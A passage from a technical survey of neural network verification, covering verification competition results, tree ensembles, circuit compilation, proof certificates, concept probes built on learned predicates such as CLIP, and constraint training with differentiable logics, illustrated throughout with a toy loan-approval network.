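Verification has become much faster on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues examined. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish, according to Ladner and colleagues. The competition now allows 116 seconds per query. It uses ten properties, though Cordeiro and colleagues count nine. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 queries. In 2026 three tools settled every query, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.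 α,β-CROWN finished many of the proofs in about two seconds each.

On the same queries, branching helped mainly with proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant that does not branch, searches for counterexamples by following the network's gradients, then tries to prove the constraint with linear bounds. It found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs.

### Tree ensembles

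Exact verification is conceptually easier for a random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote, than for a neural network. Each tree compares inputs with fixed thresholds, so its output depends only on the results of those comparisons. Darwiche describes how to write each tree as a Boolean formula, even if the inputs are continuous, and combine the formulas with a circuit that computes the majority vote.

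Suppose a bank uses three very small trees. The first votes to approve if income is at least 0.5, the second if debt is below 0.4, and the third if income is at least 0.7. Anyone who passes the third test also passes the first, so the majority vote simplifies to:

*approve if income ≥ 0.7, or if income ≥ 0.5 and debt < 0.4*

The thresholds divide incomes into three ranges and debts into two, so six cases cover every possible applicant. Raising an applicant's income or lowering their debt can only turn a failed comparison into a passed one. This forest therefore satisfies the higher-income rule and also the lower-debt rule, which the loan network breaks.

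A realistic forest has too many combinations of ranges to list, so the verifier passes the formula to a solver. Boosted trees add up scores instead of counting votes as a forest does, so their formula needs arithmetic as well as logic. SMT and mixed-integer solvers can handle both.

### Compiling a network into a circuit

A solver answers one question and has to start again for the next. Some researchers instead translate the whole model, once, into a Boolean circuit that makes many later questions easy. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, do this for networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose nodes output only 0 or 1. One of their examples is a node with inputs A, B and C that outputs 1 when

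*1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52*

Checking all eight possible inputs shows that the node computes a simple rule. It outputs 1 when C is 0 and at least one of A and B is 1, or when all three are 1. The rule can therefore replace the weights. Shi and colleagues translate every node in this way, connect the resulting circuits as the network connects its nodes, and then rewrite the combined circuit in a form with a special structure. In that form, finding an input that satisfies the circuit, or counting all the inputs that do, takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

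The main advantage of a circuit over an ordinary verifier is that it can count counterexamples, while the verifier stops at the first one. A developer could use the circuit to calculate the exact share of all possible inputs that break a constraint, without sampling. Darwiche also suggests analyzing single nodes, for example by calculating what share of the inputs that switch a node on have a particular pixel set to 1. He uses the same kind of circuit to find the few features that guarantee a decision.

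The difficult step is translating the network into a circuit. Compiling even a single node is NP-hard in general, and the circuit can be exponentially large. Shi and colleagues limit this by rounding the weights to a fixed precision, so that compilation time grows with the number of inputs times the sum of the weights' magnitudes. This let them handle hundreds of inputs instead of dozens.

Darwiche reports results from compiling two networks that tell a handwritten 1 from a 2 in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. The networks had the same architecture and differed only in the random seed used for training. The robustness of a decision was measured as the smallest number of pixel flips that would change it.

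| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Average robustness | 11.77 flips | 3.62 flips |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 flips | 13 flips |
| Size of the circuit | 3,653 edges | 440 edges |

The two networks have nearly the same accuracy, but on average it takes more than three times as many flips to change a decision of the first network as one of the second. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only whether each test image falls on the correct side of the boundary between "1" and "2", not how far the image is from that boundary.

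The averages of 11.77 flips for the first network and 3.62 for the second give equal weight to all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, almost all of which are random speckle, so they don't show how many flips a typical handwritten digit needs. The maximum is easier to apply to real digits because it holds for every image. For any handwritten digit, 27 well-chosen flips are enough to change the first network's decision, and 13 are enough for the second.

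Networks with continuous inputs can become formulas too, if the logic is fuzzy. Preto and Finger, in *Neural Networks into Łukasiewicz Logic, with Applications to Formal Verification*, translate ReLU networks, with outputs cut off at 0 and 1, into formulas whose degree of truth equals the network's output. The loan network suits this unusually well. In Łukasiewicz logic, "income and not debt" has the degree ReLU(income − debt), "income and debt" has the degree ReLU(income + debt − 1), and "or" adds degrees up to a maximum of 1. The score, cut off at 1, is therefore the degree of

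*(income and not debt) or (income and debt) or (income and debt)*

The repetition supplies the factor of 2. A reader who takes this formula as an explanation could easily misread it, because in ordinary two-valued logic it reduces to "income", as if debt made no difference. But the counterexample to the lower-debt rule shows that debt alone can change the network's decision. For larger networks, Preto and Finger warn that the first step of their translation can grow exponentially with the number of nodes.

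### What verifiers could settle in 2026

The annual competition for neural network verification tools is the best evidence of the scale at which verification now works. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 queries about 467 networks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the queries (94%), proving the constraint in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers had built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

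Results varied a lot between benchmarks. These are some of α,β-CROWN's:

| Networks | Parameters | Constraint | Time limit per query | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | advice within ranges of five measurements | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | same class for all points near a sentence | 20 seconds | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | same class after small pixel changes | 100 seconds | 80% |
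| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | same class after changes to one or more pixels | about 20 minutes | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | same class after small pixel changes | 100 seconds | 61.5% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | same class after small pixel changes | 480 seconds | 80% |

The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries about a network with 138 million parameters, but did not settle more than a third of those about transformers with fewer than 80,000. Difficulty probably depends more on how many nodes can change state within the region, and on whether the network contains operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, as transformers do. For the traffic signs, the tools found counterexamples but no proofs.

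Most of the queries are about robustness around one input. Others are about whether a controller keeps a drone stable, whether predictions for a power grid respect its physical limits, or whether an estimate of an aircraft part's remaining life stays in the expected range. Queries that compare two inputs are also becoming practical. In a separate track for less widely supported benchmarks, four tools refuted all 50 monotonicity constraints about collision-avoidance networks. This is unsurprising because nobody had trained those networks to be monotone, but a similar query could test a bank's higher-income rule.

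The sentence classifiers receive each sentence as a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks every point in a box that contains the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases. The best tools found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes. But a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence a person could type, because each box also contains points other than the sentence and its paraphrases.

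The 94% figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance of getting an answer for a new network, because the competitors vote on which benchmarks to include, and whoever proposes a benchmark often removes queries that are too easy. One benchmark deliberately includes queries that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, and the tool settled 63% of that benchmark's queries.

That benchmark comes from a larger test of image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. One of them classified 85.4% of 10,000 test images correctly. For 60.3% of the images, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier would still give the correct label after tiny pixel changes. For another 14.3%, the verifier had no answer after 1,000 seconds.

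All of these networks are much smaller than the models behind current chatbots. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, write that formal verification has severe scaling problems when applied directly to such large models, and that specifying what to prove is an equal obstacle. They recommend proving properties of the smaller components and interfaces around the model.

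### How far to trust "proved"

Verifiers are complicated programs and contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, many because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN gave one and Vibecheck gave none.

False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. For the small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. That benchmark excludes images with easily found counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues include a warning that it may not reveal unsound tools. ACT may be better at transformers, but it also gave ten wrong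 answers elsewhere, so its 200 proofs need independent confirmation.

Another entrant, SobolBox, is unsound by design. It is a good data check, but it reports its results as proofs. It samples the inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that the constraint holds if nothing it found comes close to a violation. On the collision-avoidance networks it reported 115 proofs, and the organisers found no mistakes in them. On a benchmark of image generators, two of its answers were wrong.

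Even a correct proof may not apply to the model as it runs, because most verifiers use exact arithmetic, while computers round. In exact arithmetic, an applicant with income 0.7 and debt 0.2 scores 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and gets the loan. With standard 64-bit numbers, a computer calculates 0.49999999999999994 and declines the applicant. With 32-bit numbers, it rounds to exactly 0.5 and approves. Rounding doesn't affect the earlier proofs about the loan network, because the maximum score of 0.4 is below the 0.5 threshold by far more than any rounding error.

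Rounding also caused problems in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a constraint, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the input region and ran it through one fixed version of the software. If the output fell short of violating the constraint by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample kept its points, but the organisers did not count the result against any tool that had reported a proof.

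A counterexample is easy to confirm, because anyone can run it through the network. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the proof a verifier can supply when no counterexample exists. The verifier records the tree of cases it went through and, for each final case, a list of multipliers that combine the inequalities into a contradiction. In the loan network's case with both nodes on, a counterexample would need 3i + d − 2 ≥ 0.5, with i ≤ 0.6 and d ≤ 0.6. Multiplying the limit on income by 3 and the limit on debt by 1, then adding, gives 3i + d ≤ 2.4. The score is therefore at most 0.4, which contradicts the requirement of at least 0.5. The certificate for that case consists of the multipliers 3 and 1 for the two limits and 1 for the requirement. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

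Someone who checks a certificate does not have to trust the solver that found it. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect the check, and proves that a short list of multipliers is always enough. Checking one case is fast, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of nodes. A certificate with thousands of cases is not much use to a person who wants to understand the model, even though a computer can check every line.

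Users must also trust the checker, which is itself a program. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, reports that Marabou's first checker was written in C++, which left doubts about its own rounding and correctness. Other researchers then rebuilt it in Imandra, a theorem prover with exact arithmetic, and proved the new version correct. Komendantskaya calls this version the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

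The competition does not yet require certificates, although its organisers name that as a long-term goal. Certificates would also leave one gap. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a verifier works on a copy of the network in a standard file format called ONNX, whose documentation does not define every operation precisely. If the conversion changes the network's behaviour, even a valid certificate proves the constraint only for the copy, not for the original network that the bank runs.

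## Checking constraints about concepts inside a network

Every proof about the loan network began with a formula over incomes and debts, but nobody can write a formula like that for "striped" or "stop sign" over the pixels of a photograph. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) discusses the rule that a self-driving car must slow down when a stop sign appears. To state this rule in pixels, an engineer would have to capture every shape, colour, position and angle in which a stop sign can appear. The resulting formula would itself be a stop-sign detector, so the engineer would not need machine learning.

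Researchers therefore learn the predicate from examples as well. They can then check the constraint, but the result depends on a second learned model, which makes its own errors.

### How a concept probe works

To build a probe for "striped", a developer picks a layer of the trained network, usually the last one before the final classifier. They collect some images that show stripes and some that don't, run them all through the network, and record the values h(x) that the layer outputs for each image x. They then train a small classifier on those values, usually a linear one:

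*striped(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b)*

Here w holds one weight for each value in the layer, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Training the probe changes only w and b. The network stays the same, as Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024) point out, so adding a probe doesn't alter the behaviour the developer wants to examine. After testing the probe on new images, the developer can use its output as the degree to which "striped" is true. A verifier could include a linear probe in a proof, since it is only one more weighted sum, but most researchers who use probes evaluate their constraints on data.

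The loan network's hidden layer outputs two numbers, ReLU(income − debt) and ReLU(income + debt − 1). A probe on this layer can detect "income exceeds debt" perfectly, because the first number is above 0 exactly when that is true. But no probe on this layer can reliably detect "income of at least 0.5". An applicant with income 0.3 and debt 0.1 and one with income 0.6 and debt 0.4 both produce the values 0.2 and 0, so a probe cannot tell them apart. When a probe fails, the network may have discarded the concept, or the developer may have had too few examples to train the probe.

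A successful probe can also mislead, because it shows that a layer contains information about a concept but not that the rest of the network uses it. For example, the applicant with income 0.8 and debt 0.2 produces the values 0.6 and 0, and the one with income 0.6 and debt 0.7 produces 0 and 0.3. The probe easily detects that only the first applicant's income exceeds their debt. But the output node adds the first value to twice the second, so both applicants score 0.6.

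### The zebra and the quagga

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez examined GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the photograph collection ImageNet. They trained probes for stripes, dots, zigzags and "equid", the family of horses, donkeys and zebras, using 150 images of each concept and as many negative examples. To combine the probes with the network's own "zebra" output, they used Logic Tensor Networks, the fuzzy logic framework of Badreddine and colleagues. Developers usually train networks with this framework. Here it worked as a query language: the probes and the output supplied degrees between 0 and 1, and the framework calculated the degree of a whole formula from them. The main query was

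*for all x: if equid(x) and striped(x), then zebra(x)*

The constraint scored 0.98 over 3,000 ImageNet images. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez conclude that the network classifies any horse-like object with stripes as a zebra. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the images showed such an animal, which they don't report.

The fuzzy operators make this a serious gap. Wagner's doctoral thesis, *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned* (2022), includes the same experiment and lists the strong product version of "if" and a generalised mean with p = 2 for "for all". With these settings, a score of 0.98 allows at most one complete violation among 3,000 images. That score would be impressive if 300 of the images showed zebras. But a random sample from ImageNet's 1,000 classes would contain only about three zebras, and a network that never output "zebra" would still score about 0.97.

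The brown-striped quagga was a test of a single image. The probes detected a striped equid and the network labelled it a zebra, as the rule predicts. To change this label, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez added probes for "black and white" and "colourful", treated the two as mutually exclusive, and wrote a new rule:

*for all x: if equid(x) and striped(x) and not blackwhite(x), then not zebra(x)*

This constraint scored only 0.09. Retraining the network to satisfy it raised the score to 0.94 after five iterations. For the quagga image, the degree of "zebra" fell to 0.08, while the degree of "equid and striped" was still 0.97.

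The starting score of 0.09 is too low for the images to have been a random sample of ImageNet. An image that the network does not label a zebra satisfies this rule completely, whatever the probes output. With the operators in the thesis, a score of 0.09 is therefore possible only if the network labelled at least four in five of the images as zebras while the colour probe counted them as not black and white. If the colour probe was right about these images, the score shows that the network largely ignored colour on them.

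The rise to 0.94 shows that retraining worked on the target formula, but there are several possible explanations. The network may have learned to apply "zebra" only to black and white animals, as the user wanted. It may have become less likely to label anything a zebra. Or retraining may have changed the activations so that the colour probe now classifies more of the animals as black and white. The quagga result is evidence against the last explanation, at least for that image, because the "zebra" output itself fell. It also shows that the network did not simply lose the information about stripes and horses. But one brown animal cannot show whether the network still recognises ordinary zebras, and Wagner and d'Avila Garcez don't report that or the network's overall accuracy after retraining.

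The thesis also compares these queries with TCAV, an earlier method that inspired them. TCAV uses the same kind of probe but measures whether moving the activations towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. Over 30 zebra images and nine layers of GoogLeNet, Wagner found that the TCAV scores varied considerably from layer to layer, while the fuzzy degrees were stable. He counts this as an advantage of the fuzzy queries, but the difference may arise because the two methods measure different things. Zebras have stripes, so with an accurate probe, stripes and the label "zebra" will occur together at any layer, even one where the stripes have little influence on the label.

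A second experiment in the thesis is more convincing because the right answer was known in advance. Wagner repeated a well-known demonstration in which a classifier learns to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. He chose 80 training images so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. He then trained a snow probe and ran his queries on 1,000 other images. The rule "if wolf, then snow" received a high degree, which exposed the shortcut. As Wagner acknowledges, the user still has to think to ask about snow.

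### Body parts and missed pedestrians

Schwalbe and colleagues tested whether a constraint on concepts could help find pedestrians that a detector had missed. Their rule was that body parts belong to a person. They checked it on two object detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, using probes for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles.

Each of these probes applies one small classifier at every position in a layer, producing a coarse map of where it detects a body part such as an arm. To train the probes, Schwalbe and colleagues marked body parts in images from an existing dataset that records joint positions, drawing circles around the joints and lines along the limbs. For the detector's "person" output, they gave every pixel inside a person box that box's score. In the main experiments, they used the simplest version of the rule, in which a pixel that belongs to a body part must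 itself lie inside a person box.

They measured each predicate's quality by its overlap with the ground truth, which is the area both cover divided by the area either covers. A perfect match scores 1. The last row gives the range of the rule's global score across three fuzzy logics, with and without calibrated probes.

| | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap for "person" | 0.81 | 0.68 |
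| Overlap for eyes | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Overlap for arms | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Overlap for legs | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Overlap for ankles | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Overlap for wrists | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Global score for the rule | 0.991 to 0.994 | 0.975 to 0.988 |

The probes were weak. If a wrist probe marked an area as large as the true one, an overlap of 0.12 would mean that only about a fifth of the marked area was correct. Part of the error may come from the circles and lines, which only roughly show where a wrist is.

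Both detectors have high global scores partly because most pixels show background, which satisfies the rule because no body part is there. Comparing the detectors is more informative. The scores of EfficientDet, the less accurate detector, fall short of 1 by two to three times as much as those of Mask R-CNN.

To find missed people, Schwalbe and colleagues looked for places where a probe responded but the detector reported no person. This check adds very little computation, so a car could run it while driving. They counted an image as faulty if missed people filled at least half of a 33 × 33 pixel window, about as tall as a typical head, anywhere in the image. With one alarm threshold for EfficientDet, the check flagged at least 98% of the faulty images (recall), and at least 60% of its alarms were correct (precision). With a stricter threshold, at least 95% of the alarms were correct, but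 the check found only about a tenth of the faulty images.

A check can achieve high recall by raising an alarm for almost every image, so these figures need a baseline. One useful measure is the chance that the check ranks a random faulty image above a random sound one, which would be 0.5 for guesswork. It was at most 0.70 for EfficientDet and 0.63 for Mask R-CNN. Schwalbe and colleagues also report that 27.7% of images were faulty, which fits their results for Mask R-CNN but not those for EfficientDet. At that rate, raising an alarm for every image would give an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.43, while the best version of the check reached 0.47. The check was better at locating errors within images, where the chance of ranking a missed pixel above another was 0.83 to 0.85.

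They also reversed the rule: a person should have a body part, so a box without one may be a false detection. Such errors made up only 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's boxes and 0.03% of EfficientDet's, and the best F1 score was only about 0.25.

The rule seems more useful for understanding the detectors than for supervising them. In the images with the worst violations, Schwalbe and colleagues found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, and that Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small when an object divided the view of a person's body into separate parts. They suggest adding such images to the training data.

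### Neural networks inside the specification

Xie and colleagues didn't put a probe on the model's own activations. They trained a separate network g to recognise stop signs and used it in a constraint on the driving network f:

*for all images x: if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"*

Xie and colleagues call g a specification network. A verifier can translate both networks into formulas and search for a counterexample, as it would for a single network. They extended the verifier Marabou into a tool that does this.

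The experiments used small classifiers for handwritten digits and ten types of German traffic sign, with images as small as 14 × 14 pixels, rather than an actual driving network. One constraint, a simpler version of the stop-sign rule, was that if g recognises class c, then f must output c. Another required two networks with different architectures to give nearly the same outputs for every image.

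The remaining constraint used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An autoencoder tends to do this badly for images unlike those it learned from, so its error can serve as a learned definition of the domain:

*for all x: if ‖g(x) − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x) = c, then the confidence of f in c is above δ*

Five repetitions with different networks gave a total of 2,200 verification tasks, each with a 30-minute limit. For the digits, the tool found a counterexample in every task except one, which timed out. For the traffic signs, it proved the class constraint and refuted the other two in every case. The many refutations were to be expected because the networks had not been trained to satisfy the constraints.

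The proofs are harder to explain. They cover every possible input, including random noise, and it would be surprising if two small, separately trained networks agreed on all of it. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution of the images was responsible. The constraint may also have been satisfied vacuously. Some of the specification networks had only three layers of five nodes, and most traffic signs in the data do not belong to the class that a given network must detect. A network g that always output "no" would make the constraint true regardless of f's output. Xie and colleagues report no check for this, although one extra query for an input on which g outputs "yes" would be enough.

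With the autoencoder, the counterexamples that Xie and colleagues show look like digits. The original Marabou, which lacked it, produced images that were mostly random noise, and the researchers could not find any that resembled the dataset. The autoencoder partly solves the problem of defining a realistic domain, but only as far as it accurately represents realistic images.

### Predicates from vision-language models

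Probes and specification networks need labelled examples of each concept, but a vision-language model can be used without them. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, turns images and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings, and gives an image and a fitting caption similar embeddings. A developer can get a predicate for "metallic" by comparing an image's embedding with that of "a photo of a metallic object".

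Wagner tried this on CLIP with a picture of a factory. He trained ordinary probes on CLIP's image embeddings. They detected machines, boxes and concrete in the picture, and the rule that these together imply a factory scored 0.97 over 2,000 images. He then replaced the probes with text. Because CLIP can only choose among alternatives, he used ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts, to find alternatives to "concrete floor", such as wooden, tiled and linoleum floors. For the same picture, CLIP now gave "linoleum" a score of 0.68 and "concrete" 0.32.

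These scores depend on the list of alternatives. The two scores add up to 1, so the other floors scored almost 0. If ConceptNet had not suggested linoleum, "concrete" would have scored nearly 1 for the same picture and the same model. Whether a constraint about concrete floors passes could therefore depend on an alternative that the constraint doesn't mention.

In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) use CLIP to examine a different network, a ResNet18 classifier with ten classes such as truck, cat and ship. The two networks have different embeddings, so they trained a linear map from ResNet's embedding z to CLIP's, of the form Mz + d. Their predicates compare two concepts instead of giving each a separate degree:

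*for all z in region B: if truck(z), then wheels(z) > ears(z)*

When the network predicts "truck", its embedding of the image should be closer to captions about wheels than to captions about ears. Mangal and colleagues call such constraints formal explanations because checking them tests whether the network predicts "truck" for the right reasons.

The comparison makes proofs easy. Similarity in CLIP is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which requires dividing by the length of Mz + d. Both sides of the inequality have the same divisor, so it cancels and leaves a linear inequality. ResNet18's final classifier is also linear. A standard solver therefore needed only seconds for each constraint, even though the full network is far too complicated to check exactly this way. However, the proof covers embeddings, not images. The region B is a box that spans the lowest to highest value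 of each of 512 numbers, and much of it contains combinations that no photograph would produce.

Most of the constraints failed in large boxes. Mangal and colleagues got better results with smaller boxes, and conclude that the properties hold only in small regions. Some of the best results show little, because three boxes without any violations each contained only a single point. Before testing, the researchers had kept only constraints that held for more than 95% of the relevant training images. The failures therefore mean that the constraints don't extend from the training images to all the combinations of values around them, not that the network usually confuses wheels with ears.

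In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) use the same predicates to look for the source of an error. They take an image that ResNet18 gets wrong and CLIP gets right, map ResNet's embedding of it into CLIP's embedding space, and classify the result with CLIP. If CLIP now gets the label wrong, the embedding is probably bad, so they attribute the error to the layers that produced it. Otherwise, they attribute it to ResNet's final classifier. By this test, bad embeddings caused about 40% of ordinary mistakes and about 90% of mistakes due to tiny, deliberate changes to the image. They also detected either kind of error with about 80% accuracy by comparing the pattern of concepts in a new image with typical patterns for right and wrong answers.

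*Concept-RuleNet* (2025) combines a vision-language model with rules, but it makes predictions itself rather than verifying another model. It uses the vision-language model to extract visual concepts from training images, builds rules from those concepts, and checks for the concepts in a new image to make its prediction. Its rules may be easy to read, but they describe only its own predictions.

### When the check fails, what is wrong?

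A violation of the rule about body parts can come from an error in the detector, the probe or the rule itself. The probes' maps have a low resolution, so a probe can wrongly extend a limb past the edge of a correct person box and break the rule there. Schwalbe and colleagues also found that features of people were confused with those of animals and puppets. If a probe detects an arm on a puppet and the detector correctly reports no person, the rule is wrong, because not every arm belongs to a person.

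The quagga example is similar. The user wanted the network to stop calling the quagga a zebra, but zoologists now generally classify it as a subspecies of the plains zebra. The network's original label was defensible, and retraining made the network follow a mistaken rule, which a score between 0 and 1 could not have revealed.

A successful check can also hide errors. If a detector's early layers barely respond to a person in the dark, the "person" output and the probes for limbs may both miss the person because they depend on those layers, and the rule then holds because its "if" part is false. Xie and colleagues recommend training a specification network on different data from the model, preferably with a different architecture, to make shared errors less likely. But a separate network explains less about the model. A separate stop-sign detector can show whether the car brakes at stop signs,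 but not whether the driving network represents stop signs at all, while a probe gives at least some evidence that it does.

CLIP has elements of both, since its concepts come from outside the model but it is applied to the model's own embeddings through the map. The map can also introduce error. Mangal and colleagues report that the map explains about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings on test images. When Hu and colleagues attribute a mistake to a bad embedding, the map may sometimes be the actual cause, and they state that their method assumes a good map.

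This uncertainty remains even when a constraint is proved. Mangal and colleagues say that their verification is sound only relative to the meaning that CLIP gives each concept. A proof with a learned predicate eliminates the risk that the developer tested too few inputs, but if the predicate classifies red balloons as stop signs, the proved constraint covers red balloons too.

Some simple controls can narrow down the source of a failure. The most basic is to test the probe on images it has not seen. GoogLeNet passes 1,024 numbers to its final classifier, and a linear probe with that many inputs can almost always separate 300 training images perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training images is therefore not evidence that the probe has learned the concept. A developer can confirm this by training a probe on shuffled labels, which should do no better than chance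 on new images. If it does better, the test images are probably not independent of the training images.

The new images should also resemble those in the query. A probe that learned stripes from fabrics and wallpaper may do worse on animals in tall grass. Wagner ignored any concept whose probe was less than 85% accurate. This is a sensible precaution, but when a concept is rare, most of a probe's detections can still be wrong. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images show stripes, and the probe classifies 85% of the striped images and 85% of the others correctly. It will find 85 of the striped images and wrongly report stripes in 1,485 others, so only about one in 20 of the images it marks as striped will have stripes.

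Another control is to put an irrelevant concept into the rule. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez had probes for dots and zigzags, so they could have checked whether "equid and dotted" implies "zebra". There are few dotted horses, so with their operators this rule might also have scored close to 1. If it did, the 0.98 for stripes would be weak evidence that the network associates stripes with zebras. A probe for a random set of images would serve the same purpose. Planting a known shortcut, as Wagner did with the wolves, tests for the opposite risk, that the method fails to detect something that is there.

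Calibration makes a probe's degrees more trustworthy, but the benefit can be small. Schwalbe and colleagues found that how well calibrated a probe was depended heavily on its training loss. The worst gap between a probe's confidence and its accuracy averaged 0.15 with the standard loss and 0.62 with the Dice loss, a common choice for such maps. Calibrating the probes afterwards only slightly improved their detection of missed people. Calibration also can't help if the probe has learned the wrong concept. A probe that detects grass could give well-calibrated probabilities for "striped" on photographs of zebras and still fail on photographs taken in a zoo.

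In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) account for the concept predictors' errors when explaining a classifier's label. Their explanations use rules written by experts, for instance that a certain green bee has pollen on its hind legs and no fuzzy body hair. They first measure how often each concept predictor is wrong. For each candidate rule, they then add up the probabilities, given the predictors' outputs, of all the combinations of concepts that would make the rule true, and multiply the sum by the probability of the classifier's label under that rule. A positive reading from the stripes probe above would give a weight of 0.01 × 0.85 = 0.0085 to stripes being present and 0.99 × 0.15 = 0.1485 to their being absent, so a rule that requires stripes would get little support.

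Unlike the earlier studies, this approach treats a probe as a measuring instrument with a known error rate. It still assumes, among other things, that the predictors make their errors independently of one another, and the data used to estimate the error rates on bees were not fully independent. Mirhaji and colleagues present the chosen rule as an interpretation of the image by an expert's criteria, and do not claim that it reconstructs how the classifier reached its decision.

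## Checking a constraint after training versus imposing it during training

When Wagner and d'Avila Garcez retrained GoogLeNet on their rule about black and white animals, its score rose from 0.09 to 0.94. The first score reflects what the network had learned from ImageNet, while the second mostly reflects the retraining. A reader who sees only a score cannot tell whether the developer checked the constraint or trained the network to satisfy it.

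### What each method changes and guarantees

Verification holds a network's parameters fixed, meaning the weights and constants that training sets, and asks whether the constraint is true. Constraint training looks for parameters that make it true or nearly true. The usual way is to minimise

*prediction loss + λ · penalty*

where the penalty measures how badly the network breaks the constraint and λ sets how much that matters. A developer can also add an output layer that keeps the constraint true whatever the parameters are.

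| | What it changes | What it guarantees | For which inputs | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | nothing | the constraint is true | every input in a stated region | how this network behaves there |
| Data check | nothing | at most a limit on the violation rate | inputs drawn like the sample | roughly how often the network breaks the constraint |
| Penalty | the parameters | nothing | none, though it acts on training inputs and often on points near them | whether one network can fit both the data and the constraint |
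| Output layer | the architecture | the constraint is true | every input | little about the network underneath |

*A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (Dickens, Pryor and colleagues, 2024) explains that, once trained with a penalty, a network makes its predictions without any logical reasoning. Nothing stops it from breaking the rule on a new input, which is why the third row has no guarantee.

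### Turning a formula into a penalty

Training needs a penalty that changes gradually with the parameters, so a constraint can't simply evaluate to "true" or "false". A differentiable logic translates formulas into numbers that can serve as this penalty. DL2, a widely used one from 2019, assigns 0 to a satisfied formula and a positive number to a violated one. In DL2, "a ≤ b" becomes max(0, a − b), "and" adds the penalties of its parts, and "or" multiplies them (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024, *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning with Logical Constraints*).

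The first loan constraint requires the bank to decline everyone with an income of at most 0.3 and a debt of at least 0.8. For an applicant in that range, the DL2 penalty is essentially

*max(0, score − 0.5)*

The known counterexample, an applicant with income 0.3 and debt 1.0, scores 0.6 and has a penalty of 0.1. But suppose the training data contain only three applicants in the range, with incomes and debts of (0.1, 0.9), (0.2, 0.85) and (0.28, 0.9). They score 0, 0.1 and 0.36, so the penalty is zero for all three. Training on them would leave the network unchanged, and it would still approve the applicant in the counterexample.

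Flinkow and his co-authors had run into this limitation in their earlier experiments, which evaluated constraints only on the training data. For the 2024 comparison, they searched near each training input for a counterexample and trained on that. They searched with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input step by step in the direction that increases the penalty and moves it back whenever it leaves the allowed region.

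This search can get stuck as well. At (0.28, 0.9) the DL2 penalty is zero, and it stays zero if income or debt changes slightly, so the search has no direction to follow. Some other logics leave out the cut-off and use score − 0.5 itself. This difference is −0.14 for this applicant and increases with both income and debt, which leads the search straight to the corner.

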